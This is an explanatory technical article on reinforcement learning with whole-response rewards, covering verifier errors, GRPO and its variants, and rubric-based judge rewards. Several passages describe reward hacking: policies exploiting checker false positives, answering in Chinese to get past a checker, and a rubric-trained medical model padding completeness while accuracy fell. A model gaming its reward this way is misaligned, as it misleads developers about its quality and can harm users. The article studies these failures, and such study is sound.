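# Reward noise and judge reliability in reinforcement learning on whole language-model responses

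## Training a language model on scores for whole answers

Reinforcement learning on whole responses is a method of improving a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model gives each answer a single score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Developers use it to train models to solve mathematics problems, write software and answer medical questions. Some of the scores are wrong, and the model receives no other guidance at this stage.

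A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. Supervised fine-tuning, the older way to teach a model to answer questions, raises the probability of each token in a good answer that someone has supplied. Reinforcement learning needs only some way to tell better from worse among the model's own answers, so nobody has to supply a good answer for the model to copy.

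The policy is the model being trained. A response is one complete output, including any reasoning before the final answer; many papers call it a "rollout" or "trajectory". The sequence-level reward, or reward for short, is the single number assigned to a response.

### The loop

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) summarizes the training of reasoning models as sampling several answers to each of many questions, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeating the process on the same questions. A gradient step here is a small change to the model's parameters in the direction that most increases the average reward.

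*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such run. Each step used 32 questions and scored 16 responses to each, for a total of 512 responses, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The policy trained without seeing any worked solutions, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Write x for the prompt, y for a response, R(x, y) for its reward, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces y. The policy gradient, the formula underneath the whole family of methods, is

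$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

The factor ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the response y more probable, and R sets how far to move along it. The average reward is the sum of π times R over all possible responses. Differentiating it gives the sum of ∇π times R. Because ∇π equals π times ∇ log π, this becomes the sum of π times R times ∇ log π, which is again an average over the policy's own responses and can be estimated from a handful of samples.

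The derivative acts on the policy alone. R enters as a plain number, so nobody has to differentiate the thing that produced it, and the scorer can be a compiler, a string comparison or another company's model. The same fact lets mistakes in: an undeserved reward of 1 has exactly the same weight in the update as a deserved one. (In practice, developers first subtract a baseline, such as the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, so that below-average responses become less probable.)

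Why give one score to a response of several thousand tokens? Mostly because there is nothing to score earlier. Half a solution has no final answer, and half a program does not run. Lambert notes that reinforcement-learning researchers call this single-step structure a bandit problem: the entire response counts as one action, and the episode ends with it. The network, however, outputs only token probabilities, so the update has to happen there. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which makes its logarithm a sum:

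$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The same R multiplies every term of that sum, which is a crude way to assign credit. If a response makes an arithmetic error in its third line, corrects it in the ninth and ends on the right answer, the error gets the same reward as the correction. Over many responses, though, a habit that appears more often in successful ones than in failed ones becomes more likely on average. Some algorithms assign credit more finely by training a second network to estimate a value at every token, and process reward models do so by scoring individual reasoning steps.

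### Where the scores come from

The training loop has stayed much the same, but the source of the score has changed. Lambert traces the modern approach to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing agents on people's choices between segments of play. The score came from a reward model, a network that learns to predict those choices. OpenAI applied this method to instruction-following in 2022 with InstructGPT. It trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then optimised the language model against it on about 31,000. ChatGPT used nearly the same method. A reward model of this kind is a learned imitation of human preferences, and optimising against it has side effects. Lambert reports that responses in early systems grew longer for marginal gains in preference rankings.

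Code can check the answers to some questions. A few lines can test whether a response gives 77 as the sum of the primes below 20, whereas judging an explanation of opportunity cost means weighing clarity, accuracy and completeness. In *Tülu 3*, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with such a check and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct response received a reward of 10 and any other response 0. The 29,946 training prompts came from two sets of mathematics problems and from instructions with constraints that code can test. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the check, but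 the results were noisier than with the check alone.

Two months later, DeepSeek took the idea much further. For mathematics, it used a rule to compare the final answer, written in a fixed format, with the known one. For programming, it used a compiler to run the code against test cases. It kept learned reward models away from reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without the quality that the reward is meant to measure. It could not avoid them for general requests, so it built a reward model from 66,000 preference pairs labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model. It averaged four judgments of each pair, randomised the order of the two responses, and kept preferred and rejected responses comparable in length across the dataset. Even so, it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because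 it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Answer keys and test suites cover a limited part of what people ask. Medicine, much of science and nearly all writing have no answer to match, so developers have turned to judges, which are language models that grade the policy's responses. Part of the appeal is that judges are cheaper than people. Lambert puts a single human preference label at a dollar or more, and one from an AI model at less than a cent. To make the grading less impressionistic, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models used reference answers to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for medical and scientific questions, marking each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Developers also use rubrics for writing tasks. Lambert reproduces one for a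 request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One item requires exactly five artefacts, which a program could almost check, while another requires a sense of intrigue, which only the judge can assess.

### Errors in the score

A verifier is anything that scores a response automatically, whether an answer-matching rule, a test suite or a model; a judge is a verifier that is itself a language model. To say that a verifier has made a mistake, one needs two rewards: r\*, the one the designer intends, and r̃, the one the verifier actually gives. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, define the two basic error rates for pass-or-fail rewards this way:

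- The false positive rate is P(r̃ = 1 | r\* = 0), the share of bad responses that the verifier accepts.
- The false negative rate is P(r̃ = 0 | r\* = 1), the share of good responses that the verifier rejects.

A string matcher with "1/2" in its answer key rejects "0.5", which is a false negative. A test suite for a Fibonacci function can produce a false positive if it checks only the inputs 0, 1 and 10, because a program that just stores those three answers will pass.

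The two rates have different denominators, so on hard questions a verifier that accepts only a small share of bad responses can still accept more bad responses than good ones. Suppose the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and the verifier accepts every good response and 5% of bad ones. The verifier then accepts about six of every hundred responses, and about five of those six are wrong.

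Verifier errors differ in what they depend on as well as in how often they occur. The chance of a random error depends on nothing about the response except whether it is good or bad. For example, a faulty scoring server might lose one verdict in fifty, regardless of the response, and record a zero. A systematic error depends on some other property of the prompt or response. A judge that favours long answers makes systematic errors, and so does the string matcher, which rejects "0.5" every time. The policy can learn to avoid that rejection by writing fractions. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy began answering in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English. A systematic error is exploitable when it is a false positive and the policy can learn to produce whatever triggers it.

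The everyday words for errors in graded scores are noise and bias. A judge is noisy if it gives the same essay a 6, then an 8, then a 7, and biased if it adds a point for every extra page, even if it does so consistently.

The effect of scoring errors on the policy gradient depends on how the errors vary across responses. Let e = r̃ − r\* be the error in the score. The expected update is then the intended update plus an extra term, the average of e times ∇ log π. If e has the same average for every response, the extra term is zero, because probabilities sum to one and no update can make every response more likely. If e depends only on whether the response is good, the extra term lies along the intended direction, and it weakens the update or, when errors are frequent enough, reverses it. But if e is larger for longer responses, the extra term pushes the model to write more. Sampling more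 responses does not remove this term and only makes the estimate of the wrong direction more precise.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback is the reverse. This seems to understate the bias in human feedback, because the early length problem he describes arose in systems trained on human preferences.

### What the designer meant to reward

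All of these definitions depend on r\*, which the designer chooses. Suppose a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. It gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. A reward of 1 for the first problem is correct if the designer meant to reward correct final answers, but, as Gupta and Joshi point out, it is a false positive if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. A published false positive rate therefore means little without knowing the intended reward, and an answer checker that makes no errors on one target may make many on the other.

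DeepSeek rewarded final answers and put no constraint on the reasoning, on the hypothesis that human-defined patterns of reasoning might limit what the policy could discover. Rewarding answers alone also discourages unsound methods to some extent, because they tend to fail on other problems. But the update for 16/64 raises the probability of crossing out digits, and on a narrow set of problems later updates may never lower it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in mathematics that adds criteria against spurious steps for this reason, even though an answer key is available.

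When a verifier uses a rubric, it matters whether it misapplies a criterion or correctly applies a flawed one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for both errors in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To find misapplied criteria, they gave the same responses and rubric to the training judge and a panel of three stronger models, then looked for criteria that the training judge credited and the whole panel rejected. Most often, the criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit when the response did only one. To find faults in the rubric itself, they had strong judges compare responses twice, first using the rubric and then without it.

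In the second comparison, the policy was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, and its training judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

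The content of the rubrics may explain this result. About 90% of their weight went to rewarding a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting, and under 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, both sets of graders are language models, and each configuration had a single training run. However, a bias towards length cannot explain why the rubric-free judges preferred the original model's responses, because the trained model's responses were much longer.

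Mahmoud and colleagues also trained with a weaker judge, and comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much the judge and the rubric each contributed to the loss in overall quality. Using the stronger judge reduced the loss from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the rubric, which changing the judge would not fix, but some comes from mistakes the stronger judge still made.

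## How a group of scores becomes a policy update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the standard way to turn a verifier's right-or-wrong scores into policy updates. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and DeepSeek later used it to train R1. GRPO compares each response only with other responses to the same prompt.

GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict at each token how well the full response will score, and uses that prediction as a baseline. The extra network takes a lot of memory, and it is hard to train when the only reward arrives after the last token. GRPO drops the network and uses the group's average score as the baseline.

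### From scores to advantages

The policy writes G responses to a prompt, and the verifier gives them rewards R₁ to R_G. The advantage of response i is its reward minus the group mean μ, divided by the group standard deviation σ:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_j R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_j (R_j-\mu)^2}$$

Every token of response i then receives the same advantage.

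This formula cancels the offset and scale of the reward, so only differences within the group affect the advantages. A reward of 10 for a correct answer has the same effect as a reward of 1, and a judge that takes two points off every response to a prompt leaves the advantages unchanged.

With G = 8 and a pass-or-fail reward, a group with three correct responses has a mean reward of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(3 × 5)/8, or 0.484. The table gives the advantages for this group and for a group with one correct response, first as GRPO computes them and then without dividing by the standard deviation.

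| Correct responses | Standard deviation | GRPO: correct / wrong | Mean subtracted only: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | 0.484 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.625 / −0.375 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

(Some code computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which makes every GRPO advantage about 6.5% smaller at this group size.)

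The only success in a group gets a very large advantage, +2.65, even if the verifier marked it correct by mistake. An error also changes the advantages of the other responses in the group. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of three correct responses, that response's advantage falls from +1.29 to −0.58, while the advantages of the other two rise to +1.73.

### From advantages to a gradient step

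Generating responses is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the current policy π_θ is no longer the policy π_old that wrote the responses. GRPO tracks the drift with a probability ratio for each token:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{p^{\text{new}}_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

Here p^new is the probability that π_θ gives to token t of response i, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and p^old is the probability that π_old gave to the same token.

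The full objective, which the optimiser maximises, is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big\}$$

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2.

Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it. If its response has a positive advantage, the batch can raise that probability to 0.12. Beyond that the objective is flat, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient becomes zero below 0.08. As Lambert explains, clipping only stops the update for a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. If other responses have lowered the probability to 0.07 and this response has a positive advantage,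 the gradient still applies in full.

Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step of each batch, because every ratio equals 1. The *DeepSeekMath* run took only one step per batch, so clipping never affected it. Clipping matters much more in a run like the one in *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, because that run took 16 steps per batch.

The last term, which is optional, penalises distance from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. GRPO estimates this distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, as u − log u − 1, where u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.04. If the policy has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the penalty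 lowers the token's log-probability with a gradient of size 0.02, compared with 1.29 from a correct response in the example above. The penalty's gradient is small, but it points towards the reference model at every step, whereas advantages change sign from one response to the next.

In that first application, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses to each and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

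Many later recipes set β to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty was needed because a learned reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, so the policy had to stay near that text. It argues that a rule that checks answers has no such limit. This seems right for a good answer checker, but the argument is weaker when the verifier is a judge, because a judge is also a trained model and may be less accurate on unfamiliar text.

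### Whether to divide by the standard deviation

The division looks like housekeeping, but it changes what the policy learns from each prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out its exact effect for pass-or-fail rewards. Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the correct responses in a group and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. Correct responses make up a share μ of the group and have advantage (1 − μ)/σ, and wrong ones make up 1 − μ and have advantage −μ/σ. The average of advantage times ∇ log π is therefore μ(1 − μ)/σ times (s₊ − s₋). For pass-or-fail rewards μ(1 − μ) equals σ², which leaves

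$$g=\sigma\,(s_+-s_-)$$

If we ignore clipping, the KL term and the division by length, the update points from the wrong responses towards the correct ones, scaled by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the advantages aren't divided by σ, the scale factor is σ² instead.

In the worked example, GRPO gives the group with three successes a factor of 0.484 and the group with one success a factor of 0.331, a ratio of about 1.5. Without the division by σ, the factors are 0.234 and 0.109, a ratio of about 2.1. Evenly split groups move the policy furthest with or without the division, but dividing by σ reduces the ratio between their factor and those of less evenly split groups.

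With very large groups, dividing by σ changes what the policy maximises on each prompt from its success rate p to 2 arcsin √p, which rises most steeply near 0 and 1. An extra percentage point of accuracy then raises the objective 2.3 times as much on a prompt with a 5% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate. For Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick estimated that dividing by σ raised the share of the total update that went to the hardest and easiest problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

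*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this as a bias and removes it. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), uses the advantages in the last column of the table. Lambert is less sure that it is a defect, because a prompt with one success in eight may be the hardest the policy can still learn from. A simulation by Bay and Yearick gives him some support. Across 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled on them, but the simulation represented each prompt as a single adjustable probability and used no language model. Whether dividing by σ helps on hard prompts depends largely on whether the rare successes are real, and many may be false positives. Dividing by a small σ also enlarges noise in graded scores.

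Leave-one-out baselines turn out to be nearly the same method as Dr. GRPO. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, the baseline for each response is the average reward of the other G − 1 responses. Because the baseline does not depend on the response itself, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. The group mean does include the response's own reward, but this only shrinks the advantage:

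$$R_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\Big)$$

When three of eight responses are correct, each correct response is compared with seven others, two of which are correct, so its RLOO advantage is 1 − 2/7, or 0.714. Multiplying by 7/8 gives the 0.625 in the table. Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so a slightly higher learning rate compensates.

### Dividing by length

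Dr. GRPO also removes the factor 1/|y_i|, which averages over the tokens of each response. With that factor in place, suppose two wrong responses of 500 and 2,000 tokens both have an advantage of −0.77. Each token of the short response gets a push of −0.0015, and each token of the long one gets −0.0004. The policy therefore learns to avoid long failures less strongly than short ones. Among correct responses, short ones get the stronger push, so the policy learns to favor them.

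The Dr. GRPO paper compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH questions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers to test problems much shorter, while keeping the accuracy gains. The paper also reports that all five of the popular open-source PPO implementations it examined divide by response length, although PPO's published formula does not. It suggests that this habit may come from pretraining code, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

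*DAPO* instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. It does this because very long responses often contain gibberish and repetition, which per-response averaging barely penalises. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant. Lambert prefers neither in general and warns that the balance between short and long responses can flip when the software accumulates gradients over several small batches.

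If a policy's answers grow longer during training, the judge may favour length, the optimiser may be under-penalising long failures, or the problems may need more work. It makes sense to check the optimiser's averaging before blaming the judge.

### Groups with identical scores

If every response in a group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. (The advantage formula gives 0/0, so code adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) For a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate p, all G responses get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight responses, that probability is under 1% at a success rate of 50%, but 66% at a success rate of 5%. Bay and Yearick put the average over Big-Math at 44%, so nearly half of the sampling would produce no update.

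Larger groups help, but hard prompts need very large ones. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 responses for its average update to reach 95% of what an unlimited group would give. A prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69, and with eight responses the update reaches only 54%.

*DAPO* (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) discards groups with identical scores and samples new prompts until the batch is full of groups with mixed scores. It still divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. If the verifier is imperfect, one scoring error gives a group of all-correct or all-wrong responses mixed scores, and the group passes the filter. On a prompt that the policy always fails, every group that passes the filter therefore contains at least one false positive.

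The *DAPO* team began with plain GRPO on a 32-billion-parameter model and added one change at a time, measuring accuracy on the 2024 AIME:

| Change added | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 0.20 to 0.28 | 38% |
| Penalise length gradually near the limit | 41% |
| Weight every token equally | 42% |
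| Discard groups with identical scores | 50% |

Discarding unanimous groups, the last change added, gave the largest gain, but it also uses more sampling per step. Because the changes were cumulative, the gain from each might have been different if they had been added in another order.

The first gain in the table came from fixing a scoring error. Plain GRPO had penalized any response that ran past the length limit, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Leaving overlong responses out of the update added six points. The team also rewrote its roughly 17,000 training problems so that every answer was an integer, to keep formula-parsing errors out of the reward.

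The higher clipping limit addresses a different cause of identical scores. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can only rise to 0.012 on one batch, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Unlikely tokens therefore become likely only slowly, and the team found that some groups soon consisted of nearly identical responses. Raising only the upper limit let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further on each batch and kept the responses more varied.

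### Group Sequence Policy Optimization

GRPO gives one reward to a whole response but computes a separate probability ratio for every token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that this mismatch makes training unstable. Their method, GSPO, keeps GRPO's advantages and replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the response:

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\log\rho_{i,t}\Big)$$

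$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big[s_i\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]$$

The ratio s_i is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which makes it comparable across responses of different lengths. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, the probability of a 1,000-token response rises by a factor of 2.7 and that of a 10,000-token response by a factor of about 22,000, but s_i is 1.001 for both. If s_i rises above the upper limit when the advantage is positive, or falls below the lower limit when the advantage is negative, the whole response contributes nothing to the gradient.

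The argument for using a single ratio per response starts from importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. Each sample is weighted by its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. These weights correct for the difference only on average over many samples. GRPO has only one sampled token at each position in a response, so Zheng and colleagues argue that its token weights add noise instead of correcting for the difference, and that this noise builds up over long responses. Because the reward is given to the whole response, they think the correction should also be applied to the whole response.

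The test used a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. After a single gradient update, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response had changed, which made token probabilities jump. GRPO could train the model properly only when the software stored the old choices of experts and reused them. GSPO did not need this, and it reached higher accuracy for the same computation. Its clipping limits were far narrower, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO, and it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

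The theoretical case for GSPO is weaker than its results. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that token weights approximate the whole-response weight when the two policies are close. If each token ratio is 1 + δ_t, the whole-response ratio is their product, which is roughly 1 + Σδ_t when the changes are small. The sum of the token ratios is |y| + Σδ_t, which differs from this only by a constant and so has the same gradient. The approximation gets worse over long responses. If each of 10,000 tokens becomes 0.01% more likely, the product is about 2.7, but the approximation gives 2. However, GSPO's ratio is not the importance weight either, because GSPO takes a root of it.

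Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, removed the ratio that weights each token's contribution but kept the clipping rule, which decides which tokens contribute. On GSM8K, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning from responses by out-of-date versions of itself, the learning curves were nearly identical with and without the ratio. When they removed clipping as well, training collapsed. Widening the clipping limits to 0.6 below and 2.0 above made learning faster and did no harm, except when all the responses came from the initial model.

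Yao and colleagues then repeated the test on GSPO, using a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and mathematics problems. The curves with and without the whole-response weights mostly overlapped. They call this result preliminary, and it is less surprising than the GRPO result because the clipping limits were only 0.0006 and 0.0008. Most unclipped responses therefore probably had weights very close to 1, so removing the weights could hardly have made a difference. Still, the two experiments together suggest that clipping accounts for most of the effect on training and the importance weights for little. They don't show whether clipping whole responses is better than clipping tokens, because both versions of GSPO clipped whole responses. The main evidence that it is better remains Zheng and colleagues' results on mixture-of-experts models.

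GSPO still divides by length, because the gradient of log s_i contains the factor 1/|y_i|. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that whole-response clipping worsens the resulting bias toward short responses. When the clipping range extends further above 1 than below it, GSPO drops more wrong responses than correct ones. The update then comes mostly from correct responses, and the short ones among them get the most weight. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GSPO, its responses became steadily shorter, while GRPO made them longer under the same settings. Adding harder mathematics problems to the training data made responses grow under GSPO too. They correct the bias by multiplying each response's term by its length, which raised AIME 2024 accuracy over GSPO by up to 2.9 points on a 7-billion-parameter model and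 6.9 on a 30-billion-parameter one.

### Bias in the group baseline

All these methods estimate the policy's success rate on a prompt from a handful of responses. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this estimate is biased when groups whose responses all get the same score are excluded. The advantages are then too low on average for hard prompts, where the success rate is below 50%, and too high for easy ones. When all groups are included, the average error is zero.

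Only groups with both correct and wrong responses produce an update, and this selection biases the advantages. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and writes eight responses. About two-thirds of groups contain no success, so they produce no update. The remaining groups have an average success rate of about 15%, three times the true rate. A correct response should have an advantage of 0.95 (its reward of 1 minus the true success rate), but in these groups it gets 0.83 on average. When the true rate is below 1/G, where G is the number of responses per group, a correct response's advantage is too low in every mixed group, because even one success puts the group mean above the true rate. On easy prompts, the same selection makes the penalty for wrong responses too small.

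Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias. With the true mean and standard deviation, a correct response to this prompt would get an advantage of 4.4, but GRPO with eight responses can give it at most 2.65.

Yang and colleagues conclude that policies learn too little from hard prompts. Their proposed correction keeps a running estimate of the policy's ability and gives harder prompts more weight, and it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. But the improvement does not show that the bias was harmful. When the method only subtracts the mean, the average update over all groups is the correct policy gradient times (G − 1)/G, and the unanimous groups contribute zero. The mixed groups therefore supply all of the correct update, even though each advantage in them is off. The correction may help because extra weight on hard prompts is useful, which is also the argument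 for keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

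## How judge-based rewards are built

GRPO and related algorithms take the reward as an input. When there is no answer key or test suite, developers build the reward from a judge's output. They decide what to show the judge, what it should return, and how code turns that into a number. These decisions can change which of two responses gets the higher reward, even if the judge reads both correctly.

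### One response, scored four ways

The medical training set for *Rubrics as Rewards* includes a question about a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The policy must work out how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The reference answer uses a standard formula to get 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for dissolved salts), but recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection can harm the patient.

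Suppose the policy writes response A, which quotes the patient's weight and blood values, calculates 780 mEq correctly, and recommends giving all of it within four hours.

The simplest reward comes from comparing response A with the reference answer. If the judge only checks whether the recommended doses match, A gets 0. If it rates A from 1 to 10 against the reference, A might get a 3 for its correct arithmetic. Both versions need one judge call per response and a reliable reference answer for every prompt.

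A rubric splits the judgment into parts. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, c_j = 1 or 0, and code combines the verdicts using weights w_j:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however long the rubric is. This is the published rubric for the bicarbonate question, shortened, with the weights that the team used in training:

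| Criterion | Weight | Does A meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 (essential) | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 (essential) | No |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 (important) | No |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 (important) | Only the steps |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 (important) | Yes |
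| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 (optional) | No |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 (pitfall) | No |

A strict judge gives response A 1.7 out of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.32. The fourth criterion has two parts, and a lenient judge that gives credit for meeting only one of them raises the reward to 0.45. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk of overcorrection but shows no working. It scores 0.49, only 0.04 more than the lenient score for response A, which recommends five times the dose.

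The published rubric also has numeric weights, which can reverse that order. As listed in the table, they are 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading framework, uses a formula suited to such weights, which subtracts penalties from the numerator and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. Under that formula B scores 9/22, or 0.41, while A scores 0.32 with the strict judge and 0.45 with the lenient one. A single lenient verdict would therefore rank A above B and train the policy to prefer the response with the overdose.

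With a weighted sum, a response can also fail an essential item and still earn reward. The instructions for writing these rubrics define an essential item as one whose omission makes a response invalid, but A loses only 19% of the available reward for omitting the safe dose.

The third construction avoids the arithmetic by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat the unsafe dose as decisive and give A a 2, whatever else A got right. But nobody can tell from the rating which criteria counted, and with 16 responses and only ten possible ratings, some responses must tie.

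Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine the two kinds of rubric-based and overall scoring. Their judge answers yes, part or no to each criterion, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, so A's half-met criterion would bring its rubric score to 0.39. A separate call rates the response as a whole from 0 to 10. Where a prompt contains exact requirements such as a word limit, code checks them. With each score scaled to between 0 and 1, the reward is

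$$R=\frac{s_{\text{rubric}}+s_{\text{code}}+\alpha\,s_{\text{overall}}}{2+\alpha}$$

and the code term drops out, along with its share of the denominator, when there is nothing to check. The team lowers α steadily during training. The code score is an average over checks, so a single word-limit check counts for as much as the entire rubric.

Finally, the judge can compare A with other responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, so it doesn't have to decide whether A deserves a 3 or a 4. A's reward then depends on which responses it is compared with. A loses to B, but it could win every comparison in a group where the other responses recommend 780 mEq without showing any working.

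### Choices in the judge's prompt

A yes-or-no verdict is easy to check and average, but it doesn't record degrees of quality. A graded scale does, though exact agreement is less common. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels. It gave the right label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. On four graded scales, it gave the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. This comparison is loose because there was only one yes-or-no criterion and two labels are easier to guess than several.

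Rao and Callison-Burch also let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion. By default their software skips such criteria, which is sensible for evaluation but risky as a reward, because a policy could learn to be vague about whatever it tends to get wrong. If A were so vague about the dose that the judge could not assess the second criterion, the software would drop that criterion's weight from the denominator, and A's score would rise from 0.32 to 0.40.

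A language model writes from left to right, so a judge's explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first. An explanation written afterwards can only help a person audit the result. The judge in *Rubrics as Rewards* returned a rating with no explanation. This uses only a few tokens and puts the rating in a predictable place, where a developer can also read the probability the judge gave to each alternative. Rao and Callison-Burch require an explanation with every verdict, but they warn that it may be a rationalisation and say the evidence is mixed on whether extra reasoning improves judging.

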